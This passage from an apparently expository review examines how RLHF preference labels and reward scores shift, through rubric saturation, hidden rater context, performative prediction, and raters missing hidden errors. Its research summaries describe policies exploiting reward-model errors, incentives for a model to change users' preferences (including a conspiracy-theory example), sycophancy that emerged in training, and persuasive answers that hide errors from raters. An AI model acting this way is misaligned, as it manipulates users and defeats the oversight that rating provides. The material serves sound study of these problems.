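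*RARE* (Tian, Xu et al., 2026) replaced such criteria during training. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter language model, wrote eight video scripts for each request. When all eight got full marks on a criterion, a second model compared the scripts and proposed a replacement based on a difference the rubric didn't yet cover. The judge then scored the same scripts on the new criterion, while all other criteria and scores stayed the same.

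In one case, all eight scripts included the elements the user had asked for. The replacement criterion was whether the story's events made causal sense. One script kept full marks because its ending explained the earlier clues. Another got zero because it described its ghost as a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

On twelve fixed measures of quality, scripts averaged 75.8 out of 100 when saturated criteria in the rubric were replaced and 72.0 when the rubric stayed fixed. Five doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts, and the majority preferred the script from the changing rubric in 38 pairs and the script from the fixed rubric in 13. Replacement criteria restored differences between the scripts 78.2% of the time. Tian and colleagues followed 846 replacement criteria into the second pass through the training data and found that 24.5% had also become saturated.

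Each replacement is formally a concept shift, since the judge may now score the same script differently. For example, a script that left out a required element would have lost marks under the old criterion but might not under the new one. But calling this a change of values would be misleading, because the twelve measures of quality never changed and scores on them rose. The new criteria therefore mostly captured qualities that the evaluation had measured from the start. The policy also continued to meet most of the earlier requirements.

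*MetaRubric* (2026) provides further evidence that the useful criteria depend on the policy's current mistakes. Its method revised between 30% and 61% of criteria during training, depending on the dataset. In two comparisons, training a new policy on the final rubric recovered only 5.0% and 20.7% of the gains from training with the changing rubric. It should have worked about as well if the revisions had been leading to a better permanent standard.

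However, a criterion can separate answers without being important. Eight scripts may differ in how many commas they contain, and a rubric that rewarded commas would restore differences between their scores without improving the writing. *EvoRubric* (2026) therefore checks both that a criterion is valid and that it separates the current answers. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) rewards a model for proposing criteria that vary between attempts and also correlate with getting the right final answer. That correlation can't be checked for scripts, essays or advice, which have no single right answer. Shan and Shao warn that when the criteria and the policy evolve together, they can form a feedback loop in which the criteria drift away from what people wanted.

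## Is a changed preference a new concept or the effect of an unrecorded variable?

So far, concept shift has meant a change in P(label | input), but developers decide what counts as the input. Suppose a company shows raters the same pair of answers, one long and one short, in 2023 and again in 2026. In both years, 80% of raters who have hardly used AI choose the long answer, compared with 40% of regular users. The first group makes up three-quarters of the raters in 2023 but a quarter in 2026, so the long answer's overall share falls from 70% to 50%.

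If the company recorded only the answers and the verdicts, this is a concept shift, because the input is the same but the score difference a reward model would learn falls from 0.85 to zero. If the company also recorded each rater's experience, the input is the pair of answers plus that experience. This is then a covariate shift, because the label probability for each input is unchanged and only the mix of inputs has changed.

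More generally, let x be the pair of answers, y the verdict, and h everything else that affects the verdict:

P(y | x) = ∫ P(y | x, h) P(h | x) dh

The integral averages over the values of h, weighting each by its share of the raters who see x. Here h has two values, so the integral is a sum: 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70 in 2023, and 0.80 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.50 in 2026.

Once the company records h, importance weighting works again. Weighting newcomers' old labels by 1/3 and regular users' by 3 corrects the 70% from 2023 to 50%. But it also reduces the effective sample size of 1,000 old labels to 429. If the answers had also shifted, independently and by as much as in the earlier company example, the effective sample size would be 132.

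Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's feedback but that the reward model doesn't receive. Their examples include the rater's identity, the objective the rater judged by, and the day of the week. As outputs improve, hidden context is also likely to include the models a rater has used, the rater's expertise and tiredness, and the answers the rater has just seen. Such a variable causes a shift only if its distribution changes. If a fifth of raters are tired in every round, tiredness affects the labels but doesn't make them drift.

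### Reference points

Past experience is one candidate for the unrecorded variable, and psychologists have studied it for decades. Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, which he set out in full in a 1964 book, holds that a person's reference point is a weighted average of all the similar items they have encountered. The theory began as an explanation of colour vision (Edwards, 2018, *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics*). *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* (Birnbaum and Rouvere, 2023) cites a 1963 study that asked people when middle age is. Children of about 10 put it at 36 on average, students at 41, and people in their seventies at about 49.

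If this theory is right, better answers raise the average, so the rating of any given answer falls. Choices between two answers stay the same, as they do when the acceptance threshold rises in the model of Arena votes.

In 1965 Allen Parducci proposed an alternative, range–frequency theory, in which a rating depends on the whole distribution of items and not just their average. For an item of quality s, its position on the rating scale, from 0 to 1, is

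w × (share of the other items that rank below it) + (1 − w) × (s − worst) / (best − worst)

The weight w is typically about 0.5. Suppose a rater sees seven answers worth 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10. On a seven-point scale, the answer worth 5 gets a rating of 4.5 and the answer worth 7 gets 5.6. If a better model then produces answers worth 0, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, the same two answers get 3.0 and 4.6. Both ratings have fallen, as in Helson's theory, but the gap between them has grown from 1.1 to 1.6 because more answers now lie in that part of the range. This would lead raters to exaggerate the differences that remain once most answers are good. If instead only the best of the original seven answers improved, from 10 to 20, the gap would shrink. The prediction therefore depends on whether models mostly produce fewer bad answers or raise the quality of their best ones.

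Birnbaum and Rouvere tested the two theories, along with four others, by asking people how satisfied they would be with various salaries. Each person saw one of two lists of 22 salaries paid for the same work. A salary of $46,000 ranked ninth from the bottom in the first list and fourteenth in the second, although the second had the higher average. Adaptation-level theory therefore predicts that people who saw the second list would be no more satisfied with $46,000, but they were more satisfied. This analysis left out 104 of the 325 participants, many of whom had given every salary the same rating. Only range–frequency theory fitted the results of all the experiments.

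Full-time workers earning over $52,000 rated the listed salaries lower than people earning less did. Someone who uses a strong model every day may likewise rate a mediocre answer lower than someone who doesn't.

These results concern ratings. Comparisons may be less sensitive to context, though it can still affect them. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) argue that context affects how people turn a subjective value into a reported rating, a step that raters skip when they only pick the better answer. But Vlaev, Chater and Stewart (2007) found that people's choices about saving and investment risk also depended on the range and rank of the options.

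Reference points can also move within a single session. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare after the first 200 dots, people started to call purple dots blue. This happened even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, or paid them to stay consistent. In another experiment, people reviewing research proposals rejected more of the ambiguous ones once clearly unethical ones had become rare. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* replicated the colour result and showed that range–frequency theory can predict its size and how it develops over time.

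By analogy, raters may start to call mediocre answers bad as truly bad ones disappear. However, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast the 2018 result with studies of visual search, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Looking for a security hole in a long program is more like visual search than like naming a colour. Raters could therefore become harsher about visible flaws while missing a larger share of hidden ones.

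### One reward model for different raters

When raters differ in ways the dataset doesn't record, a reward model has to combine their preferences into one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare all pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of being preferred to the others. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average benefit to users.

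Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of benefit from reading about it, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant benefits users by 1.2 points on average, but 80% of them would vote against it. If the share of high-income users falls to 40%, most users would vote for it, although no user has changed their mind and the average benefit is positive in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that comparisons alone don't always contain enough information to rank answers by average benefit.

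One way to detect hidden context is to train reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score, then calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain. This was tested on a dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the two were combined without recording the objective.

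The missing objective led ordinary reward models to score harmful answers above safe ones more often. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, the model trained on harmlessness data did so 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the model trained on the combined data. A low r² shows that something is missing, but not what it is or whether it is changing over time.

### Distressed and inconsistent raters

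Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that the unrecorded variable may be the rater's state of mind. They suspect that prolonged strain, for instance from labelling distressing material, makes raters prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If raters in this state produce a fraction f of the labels, and the state raises their chance of choosing such an answer by δ, the overall chance rises by f × δ.

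With the illustrative values of 20% and 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, and the learned score difference rises by 0.12. With a KL penalty of strength 0.05, as in an earlier example, the best policy would multiply the ratio of the validating answer to the other by about 11. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the shift. Shared conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. If raters work in groups of 200 and their labels have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

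Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's suggestion that strain affects preference labels is still a hypothesis. They have no direct evidence for it, and the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators. They propose using session length, the time between judgements and the recent share of distressing prompts as proxies for a rater's state, which datasets rarely record. The hypothesis would gain support if preferences changed with these proxies after researchers controlled for topic, model version and changes in instructions.

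There is better evidence that individual raters are inconsistent. In one dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the same person's scores for nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 19.9% of cases. One rater gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the figure was 35.7%. This figure overstates the inconsistency because four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in meaning. For the three pairs with the same meaning, ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

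The average rating could shift if the share of inconsistent raters changed. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the other half, so if such raters grew from 50% to 80% of the pool, the average would fall by about 4 points without anyone changing how they rate. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so recording those traits would not correct the shift. Developers would need to measure inconsistency directly by showing each rater some items twice.

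### Scores that move while every preference stays fixed

A reward model's scores can change even if neither the raters nor their circumstances do. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) points out that a reward model scores each answer by implicitly comparing it with the other answers in its training data. If the policy starts producing different answers, the scores can change too.

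One of their examples has three answers and three equally large groups of raters. The first group always prefers A to B, the second always prefers B to C, and the third always prefers C to A. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. Overall, two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can fit this cycle, so the best compromise depends on how often raters see each pair. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model for two policies gives these scores, which are set to average zero:

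| What the policy writes | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% A, 90% B, 5% C | 0.59 | 0 | −0.59 |
| 5% A, 5% B, 90% C | −0.59 | 0.59 | 0 |

Under the first policy, most comparisons between different answers pit B against A or C, and A gets the highest score as a result. Under the second, most pit C against A or B, and A gets the lowest score. The second reward model predicts that only 24% of raters prefer A to B, when 67% do. This is a covariate shift with a misspecified model, so importance weighting can correct it. Weighting each old comparison of A with C by 18, and each old comparison of A with B by 1/18, turns the first row into the second. Someone who looked only at the scores might conclude that raters had come to like A less.

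Retraining may never settle on one answer. When the policy mostly writes B, A scores highest. Once training has made A the usual answer, C scores highest, and once C is the usual answer, B does again.

Munos and colleagues avoid this by training a pairwise preference model, which takes both answers as input and predicts which one raters will prefer. With enough comparisons of each pair, it predicts the correct 67% whichever policy wrote the answers. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats. In this example, that policy writes each answer a third of the time.

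This solution is also less sensitive to small changes in the mix of raters. Suppose raters compare all pairs equally often, and the first group falls from 34% to 33% of raters while the other two stay equal. The highest-scoring answer changes from A to B, so a policy trained only to maximise the score would switch completely. In Munos and colleagues' solution, no answer's share changes by more than about one percentage point. But a pairwise model still averages over the groups, so its predictions become outdated if the mix changes substantially.

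### When recording the variable helps

The hidden-variable argument is trivially true if h is the date. Every concept shift then becomes a covariate shift, but no old label has a new date, so developers have nothing to reweight. The variable h is useful only if people with the same value of h still judge the same way as before. Experience with Chatbot Arena doesn't meet this condition, because people whose first recorded votes came later were harsher from the start. Experience with AI in general might meet it, but the voting records don't include it.

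The old and new values of h must also overlap, and for experience of AI they often don't. Nobody in 2023 had used a 2026 model. Suppose that in 2023, people who had never used AI accepted 80% of a set of answers, users of a weak model accepted 70%, and users of the best model accepted 60%. If today's best model is two more steps of the same size ahead, a straight line predicts that its users would accept 40%. If the effect levels off, the figure might be 55%. The old labels are consistent with both predictions. Psychological theory could suggest a shape for the curve, but Helson's and Parducci's theories differ on which features of past experience matter.

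The overlap is better in the other direction, because some people in 2026 have still never used a strong model. Their ratings could help estimate how the raters of 2023 would have judged today's answers, although people who have avoided AI for this long may be unusual in other ways. However, developers usually need to know how today's users would judge the old answers.

Overlap is easier to achieve for other variables. Some raters in 2023 were tired and some were experts, so developers can use records of session times and raters' qualifications if they kept them. They can recreate the effect of recently seen answers by showing new raters a batch with the same mix of good and bad answers as in 2023. They can also ask some new raters to follow the old instructions.

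After recording h, developers still have to choose a target distribution for it. If more raters are now tired, it makes sense to give tired raters' labels less weight instead of matching the new mix. If more raters and more of the product's users have used better models, the new mix is probably the right target. The weighting formula is the same in both cases, so developers have to decide separately whose judgements the reward model should predict.

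## Can a model change the preferences it is later trained on?

People's experience with AI can affect how they judge an answer. If a company trains a model on people's choices, releases it, and then collects more choices to train the next one, the new choices may reflect preferences that the first model helped to create.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) develops a general theory of such loops. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper, D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. It covers both inputs and labels, so a change in it can be covariate shift, concept shift or both.

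### Stable models and optimal models

The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it brings about would return the same model. It is performatively optimal if its error on the data it brings about is no higher than any other model's error would be on the data that other model would bring about.

One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples can be adapted to preferences. A company predicts what share of raters prefer detailed answers to brief ones, and its model writes more detailed answers when the predicted share is higher. People come to like what they see often, so each point above 50% in the prediction adds 0.3 points to the true share:

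true share = 64% + 0.3 × (predicted share − 50%)

If the company first predicts 50%, the true share turns out to be 64%. It retrains and predicts 64%, which raises the true share to 68.2%. Further rounds give 69.5% and 69.8%, and the process settles at the stable point of 70%, where the prediction is correct.

But the stable prediction isn't optimal, in the sense of having the lowest possible error. If each vote counts as 1 for the detailed answer and 0 for the brief one, and the error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the votes, the error at the stable point is 0.210. Predicting 85% would raise the true share to 74.5% and lower the error to 0.201. The prediction would be 10.5 points too high, but the raters would agree with each other more, which makes their votes easier to predict. The company would get this lower error by changing people's preferences more than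 retraining does, whether or not the change was good for them.

Retraining converges in this example because each round reduces the distance to the stable point to 30% of what it was. More generally, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. If the data respond too strongly, retraining may never settle. In one such case, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so the retrained model alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Raters would cause the same alternation if they always wanted the style that the latest model had stopped using.

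A developer can check for stability by retraining once. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, write that confirming an optimum is much harder, because it requires knowing how the data would change under every other possible model. They also note that the basic theory assumes an environment without memory, which responds to each model as if it were the first. This assumption fits poorly with raters who remember last year's model, though some later versions of the theory drop it.

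### Changing the answers or changing the people

A model can affect its future training labels by changing which answers people judge or by changing the people who judge them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) draws a similar distinction for news recommendation. If inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away, the mix of readers changes, which is covariate shift because the reader is part of the input. If the articles make a given reader more interested in inflammatory news, that is concept shift.

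The first loop can cause trouble even when preferences are fixed. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study a policy whose answers become training data for the next reward model. Each answer earns a score now and also affects the scores that the retrained reward model will give later. Ordinary training ignores the second effect. A policy that took both into account would maximise

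effective reward = current score + steering term

where the steering term measures how training on the answer would change the policy's future scores. In a simplified version, it is proportional to the answer's true value minus its current score. Overrated answers lose reward because labelling them would expose the mistake, and underrated answers gain.

A policy trained without this term can exploit the reward model's errors, which retraining then reinforces. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse. In a simulation where they knew the true value of every action, the ordinary policy approached the best action and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it. Two limits of the reward model may explain why retraining reinforced errors here but helped in the experiments with fixed judges described earlier. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to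 represent the true values. The reward model also trained on only the 50 most recent samples, so it may have forgotten what it learned from earlier ones.

They also tested the correction on a 1-billion-parameter language model, using a frozen model to simulate the raters. On 817 questions from a truthfulness test, the corrected policy won 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties. However, this version queried the simulated rater while choosing between answers, which a developer couldn't do with real raters at every step. A more practical version, which estimated the correction from successive reward models, won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. The one-sided p-value was 0.029, and a two-sided test would give 0.057, so the evidence for this version is weak.

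The simulated rater never changed, so this loop involves only covariate shift. The old labels stay correct, and a large enough reward model could learn from them and the new labels together. In the second loop, the old labels can become outdated.

### When preferences follow the outputs

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, propose a mathematical model of the second loop. In each round, a generator produces several items and users pick the ones they like. The developer trains the next generator on these picks, sometimes mixed with reference data from elsewhere, and users' preferences then move towards whatever the new generator produces:

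p_new(x) = (1 − η) × p_ref(x) + η × p_old(x) × H(x)

w_new = (1 − β) × w_old + β × (average features of the new outputs)

In the first equation, p(x) is the share of outputs that are item x, p_ref(x) is its share of the reference data, and η is the fraction of training data that comes from users' picks. H(x) is the factor by which picking raises or lowers the item's share. In the second equation, w is how much users value each feature, and β is how quickly their preferences adapt. An item's reward is the sum of its features, weighted by w. If users choose between two items at a time, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they choose among very many items, H(x) is proportional to e^(τ × reward), the same exponential tilting as before, where τ sets how sharply users favour higher rewards.

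Suppose a model writes lists 90% of the time and essays 10% of the time, and the developer trains it only on the outputs users pick. Users value essays at 0.55 and lists at 0.45, τ is 1, and each round has many candidates. If preferences stay fixed, each round multiplies the ratio of essays to lists by e^0.1, or about 1.11. Essays overtake lists in round 22 and eventually replace them. But if β is 0.1, users see so many lists that after two rounds they value lists at 0.53 and essays at 0.47. Lists then replace essays, but only because the model wrote more of them at the start.

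Wei and colleagues prove that without reference data, any item with distinct features can take over if its initial share is large enough and users' initial preferences are close enough to its features. With enough reference data, the system instead reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point. Their proof requires

η × (L_p + 2L_w) < 1

where L_p = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)) limits how strongly the new outputs respond to the old ones, and L_w = 2τe^(4τ) limits how strongly they respond to preferences. This condition is sufficient but extremely strict. When τ is 1, users' picks can make up at most 0.28% of the training data. When τ is 5, as in the main experiments, the limit is about one part in ten billion.

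In practice, much less reference data was enough. A generator of small images started with roughly equal shares of ten classes, and the simulated users valued only airplanes. After 20 rounds of training only on the images they picked, over 95% of the generated images showed airplanes. When the users started with a preference for cats, cats came to dominate. But when 90% of the training data came from a balanced set of real images, the class shares stayed close to equal in both cases.

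These preferences were lists of numbers updated by the second equation, not measurements from real people. They also changed little, because β was only 0.01. At least 82% of the original preference for airplanes remained after 20 rounds, so airplanes would have taken over even with fixed preferences. The experiments mainly show the effect of repeated selection. They don't show whether, or how quickly, real preferences follow a model's outputs in this way.

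### Evidence from real users

Using AI can change people's preference for it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After five minutes, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The effect appeared both in people who had initially preferred AI and in those who had preferred a human.

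Some of the people who changed their preference may simply have been better informed, because those who talked to the chatbot found it more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. In another study, which followed 981 people for 28 days, daily conversations with ChatGPT also shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. Both results concern whom people want to talk to, which may change more easily than their judgement of two written answers.

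Other changes fade quickly. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 US adults give advice on real dilemmas. Some first talked to a chatbot instructed not to recommend a decision, while others read fixed AI-written text. The conversations moved people's reported values towards personal interests and away from social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations compared with the fixed text. By the next task, which involved no AI, the difference had almost disappeared. If the same happens to ratings, labels collected right after a conversation could record a passing effect as a preference.

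Some preferences may last much longer. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recontacted 530 people who had rated AI answers two years earlier, in 2023. In blind conversations, these people preferred models trained on the 2023 ratings to the same model without that training, so the ratings were evidently still useful despite rapid progress in AI. But people can keep wanting accurate, polite answers while becoming stricter about what counts as accurate. The training also made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People rewarded these traits in short tests, but Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects.

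### Does training reward a model for changing people?

A model can change preferences by accident, as in the example with lists and essays. Changing people is more worrying when it improves the model's performance in training, because the model may then learn to do it. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden if the learning algorithm behaves as though the incentive didn't exist, and revealed if the algorithm would learn to act on it given enough capacity and experience.

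In one of their tests, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable in the next round, which reduces future error. Models trained in the ordinary way almost never did this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many learners then made worse predictions in the current round that made the next round easier to predict, even though error was measured the same way as before.

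Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated news recommender. They built the simulation so that showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic and could affect whether they came back. Population-based training improved accuracy sooner, but changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Rotating the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, solved the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well for the recommender.

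In RLHF, the reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains against it, so the policy gains no reward in that round from changing how people will judge later. But a company may release several versions and keep the one with the best ratings after six months. This selection works like population-based training, and it could favour a version that had made its users easier to please. The foresight that Gauthier and colleagues add helps in the first loop because the true preferences are fixed. It would be risky if it also covered changes in people, because a policy that could earn future reward by changing their preferences would have an incentive to do so.

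### Which preferences should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines which preferences a model should satisfy if it can also change them. In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them would make him a conspiracy theorist who rates further exposure at +100.

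If the system maximises Bob's current satisfaction at each step, it will turn him into a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans at least three steps ahead, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss. Evaluating outcomes by his final preferences is worse, because the change is then worthwhile even when the system plans only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to standard RLHF, in which people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

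Using initial preferences would protect Bob, but it could trap other people in theirs. A therapy chatbot trained on a user's initial preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the user would otherwise have questioned. Collecting new preferences may not help if the chatbot has already strengthened the old ones. Acting on initial preferences can even change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one after he wanted to stop.

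Carroll and colleagues consider five other objectives:

| Objective | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Use the preferences people would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences beyond what would have happened anyway |
| Use current preferences, but forbid any influence on them | May allow the AI to do almost nothing |
| Consider only the immediate reward | Can still favour influence, such as clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
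| Choose one set of preferences as the correct one | Somebody has to decide which set |
| Act only if no set of preferences the person could come to have would rate the result below inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

We can't tell from Bob's ratings which objective is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same ratings could come from influence that seems desirable. If the system showed Bob difficult novels, which he hated at first and later loved, many people would call that education.

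Preference labels have the same limitation. Suppose the share of programmers who choose the more heavily commented program falls from 60% to 35%, as in the earlier example. Perhaps better models showed them that clear code needs fewer comments. Or perhaps the company shortened its model's answers to save money, and programmers forgot how useful comments could be. In the first case, the company should train on the new labels. In the second, the old labels may be a better guide to what helps programmers. But the new labels could be identical in both cases, so they can't show which one occurred. A randomised experiment could show that the model caused the change, but it wouldn't distinguish the cases either, because the model caused the change in both.

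Harsanyi's idea of informed preferences offers a partial test. The company could tell programmers why the answers became shorter, have them maintain both kinds of code for a month, and then ask again which they prefer. But asking people whether they endorse their new preferences isn't always enough, since Bob would endorse his after becoming a conspiracy theorist. For code, the company can also measure how long repairs take and how many bugs remain. A poem or a conversational style may have no such independent measure, in which case the company has to make a value judgement.

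Current preferences are a reasonable default training target because they belong to the people who now use the model. Developers can train on them without rewarding the model for changing them. Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing an incentive to change preferences from adding an incentive to preserve them. They favour the first in many cases, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence. Developers should be more suspicious when preferences move towards answers that are cheaper to produce or keep people using the product longer, since the company would benefit from the change even if its users didn't.

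## What do preference labels measure when raters cannot judge the answers?

When raters can no longer tell which answer is better, correcting old labels for covariate shift reproduces the raters' mistakes. The harm depends on how often raters miss errors and what they base their choices on when they miss them.

Suppose one of two answers contains a hidden error. A rater spots the error with probability d and picks the other answer. A rater who misses it goes by surface appeal, such as layout or a confident tone, and picks the better answer with probability g. The better answer therefore wins with probability

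P = d + (1 − d) × g

On short programs, d might be 0.8 and g 0.5, so raters choose the better program 90% of the time. If d is only 0.2 on long programs, they choose it 60% of the time. A reward model would still learn the right ranking, but the score difference shrinks from 2.2 to 0.4. If the faulty programs are also better presented, g might fall to 0.3. Raters then choose the better program only 44% of the time, the score difference becomes −0.2, and training favours the faulty program.

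Collecting more votes makes this last case worse. One rater picks the faulty program 56% of the time, a majority of 101 independent raters picks it 89% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 picks it more than 99.9% of the time. If d is above one half, the majority is more likely to pick the correct program, however misleading the presentation. When d is 0.2, the same result requires g to be above 0.375.

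Both numbers can fall while the raters stay the same. Errors become harder to spot as answers get longer and more technical, and surface appeal becomes a less reliable sign of quality as the policy learns to make all its answers look good.

Importance weighting can turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. Suppose g is 0.3 for all programs, so raters choose the correct program 86% of the time when the programs are short and 44% when they are long. Short pairs make up 90% of the old data but only 10% of the pairs from the new policy. If the reward model can't distinguish short pairs from long ones, it learns a single score difference between correct programs and polished, faulty ones. Without weights, it fits the old average of 82% and scores the correct programs higher. Weighting lowers the average to 48%, so the faulty programs score higher. The weighted figure correctly predicts how often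 raters would choose the correct programs under the new policy. The unweighted model ranks the programs correctly only because it applies a rate learned mostly from short pairs to long ones, which raters judge less accurately.

Absolute verdicts have a similar problem, since developers see only the errors that raters catch. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the number of undetected errors as V × p × (1 − d), where V is the number of outputs, p is the share with an error, and d is the share of those errors that raters catch. Suppose a better model lowers p from 20% to 10%, while d falls from 80% to 20%. Among 1,000 answers, reported errors fall from 160 to 20, but missed errors rise from 40 to 80. Naito's argument is theoretical but draws on evidence from patent offices. When a promotion leaves examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those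 patents are less likely to be valid.

### How many errors do people miss?

Researchers can't work out d, the chance that a rater spots the error, from votes alone. If the better answer gets 60% of the votes, raters might spot the error 20% of the time and pick either answer with equal chance otherwise (d = 0.2, g = 0.5), or they might never spot it and still pick the better answer 60% of the time (d = 0, g = 0.6). To measure d, researchers need answers whose errors they already know.

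Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to vary the tone of 1,500 answers from five language models. Crowdworkers checked the answers for errors, and the three researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out answers where the model refused the request:

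| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers caught at most about a fifth of the errors in ordinary answers, a tenth in authoritative ones and half in cautious ones. These figures assume that every error they flagged was real. They were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but at the typical hourly rate, the payment covered less than three minutes per pair of answers. Separate raters tended to give higher quality scores to more assertive answers (a correlation of 0.68).

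The researchers' own percentages are rough, because they divided 300 answers among five styles. They also knew what they were testing. The models were weak by today's standards, so we can infer little about current models from these error rates. The effect of tone is more likely to have lasted, because it depends mainly on the readers.

Experts miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors planted in the assessments and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct assessments. They also rarely acted on their doubts, revising their own ratings 21% of the time when the AI was wrong and 17% of the time when it was right. If d were 0.44, the better answer in a comparison would still win a majority unless g fell below about 0.11, but raters making absolute judgements would miss more than half the errors.

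Mathematical proofs show why a careful reader can miss an error. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave ten unpublished research problems to four AI systems and recruited 30 mathematicians to referee the resulting 39 proofs. Two or three specialists read each proof. They often found the routine steps worked out in meticulous detail and the hardest ones glossed over, sometimes with a citation to a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. If one of a proof's 50 steps is wrong and a rater has time to check ten at random, d is 0.2, and the correct steps will probably have made a good impression.

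The specialists often disagreed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reused these proofs as a test set, leaving out one error-prone system and any proof on which the specialists disagreed. Only 16 of about 30 proofs from the other three systems remained. Some of the disagreements may have been about whether a flaw was minor or major. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), two people grading human-written mathematics gave exactly the same score 82% of the time and never disagreed severely. But they had a detailed rubric and graded different problems, so we can't attribute the difference in agreement to AI authorship.

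High agreement wouldn't prove that the raters were right, either. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, makes this point about journal referees, citing earlier work by Löwe. In the model above, if d is 0.05 and everyone who misses the error chooses the polished answer, two raters agree 90.5% of the time, and in nearly all of those cases both are wrong.

An error that reviewers miss doesn't always invalidate a paper's main conclusions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an automated referee found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints by OpenAI. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and outside experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions still held after the corrections. A rater who preferred one of these papers to a flawless but trivial one could have chosen the better paper while wrongly believing it had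 no errors.

### What does "unsure" mean?

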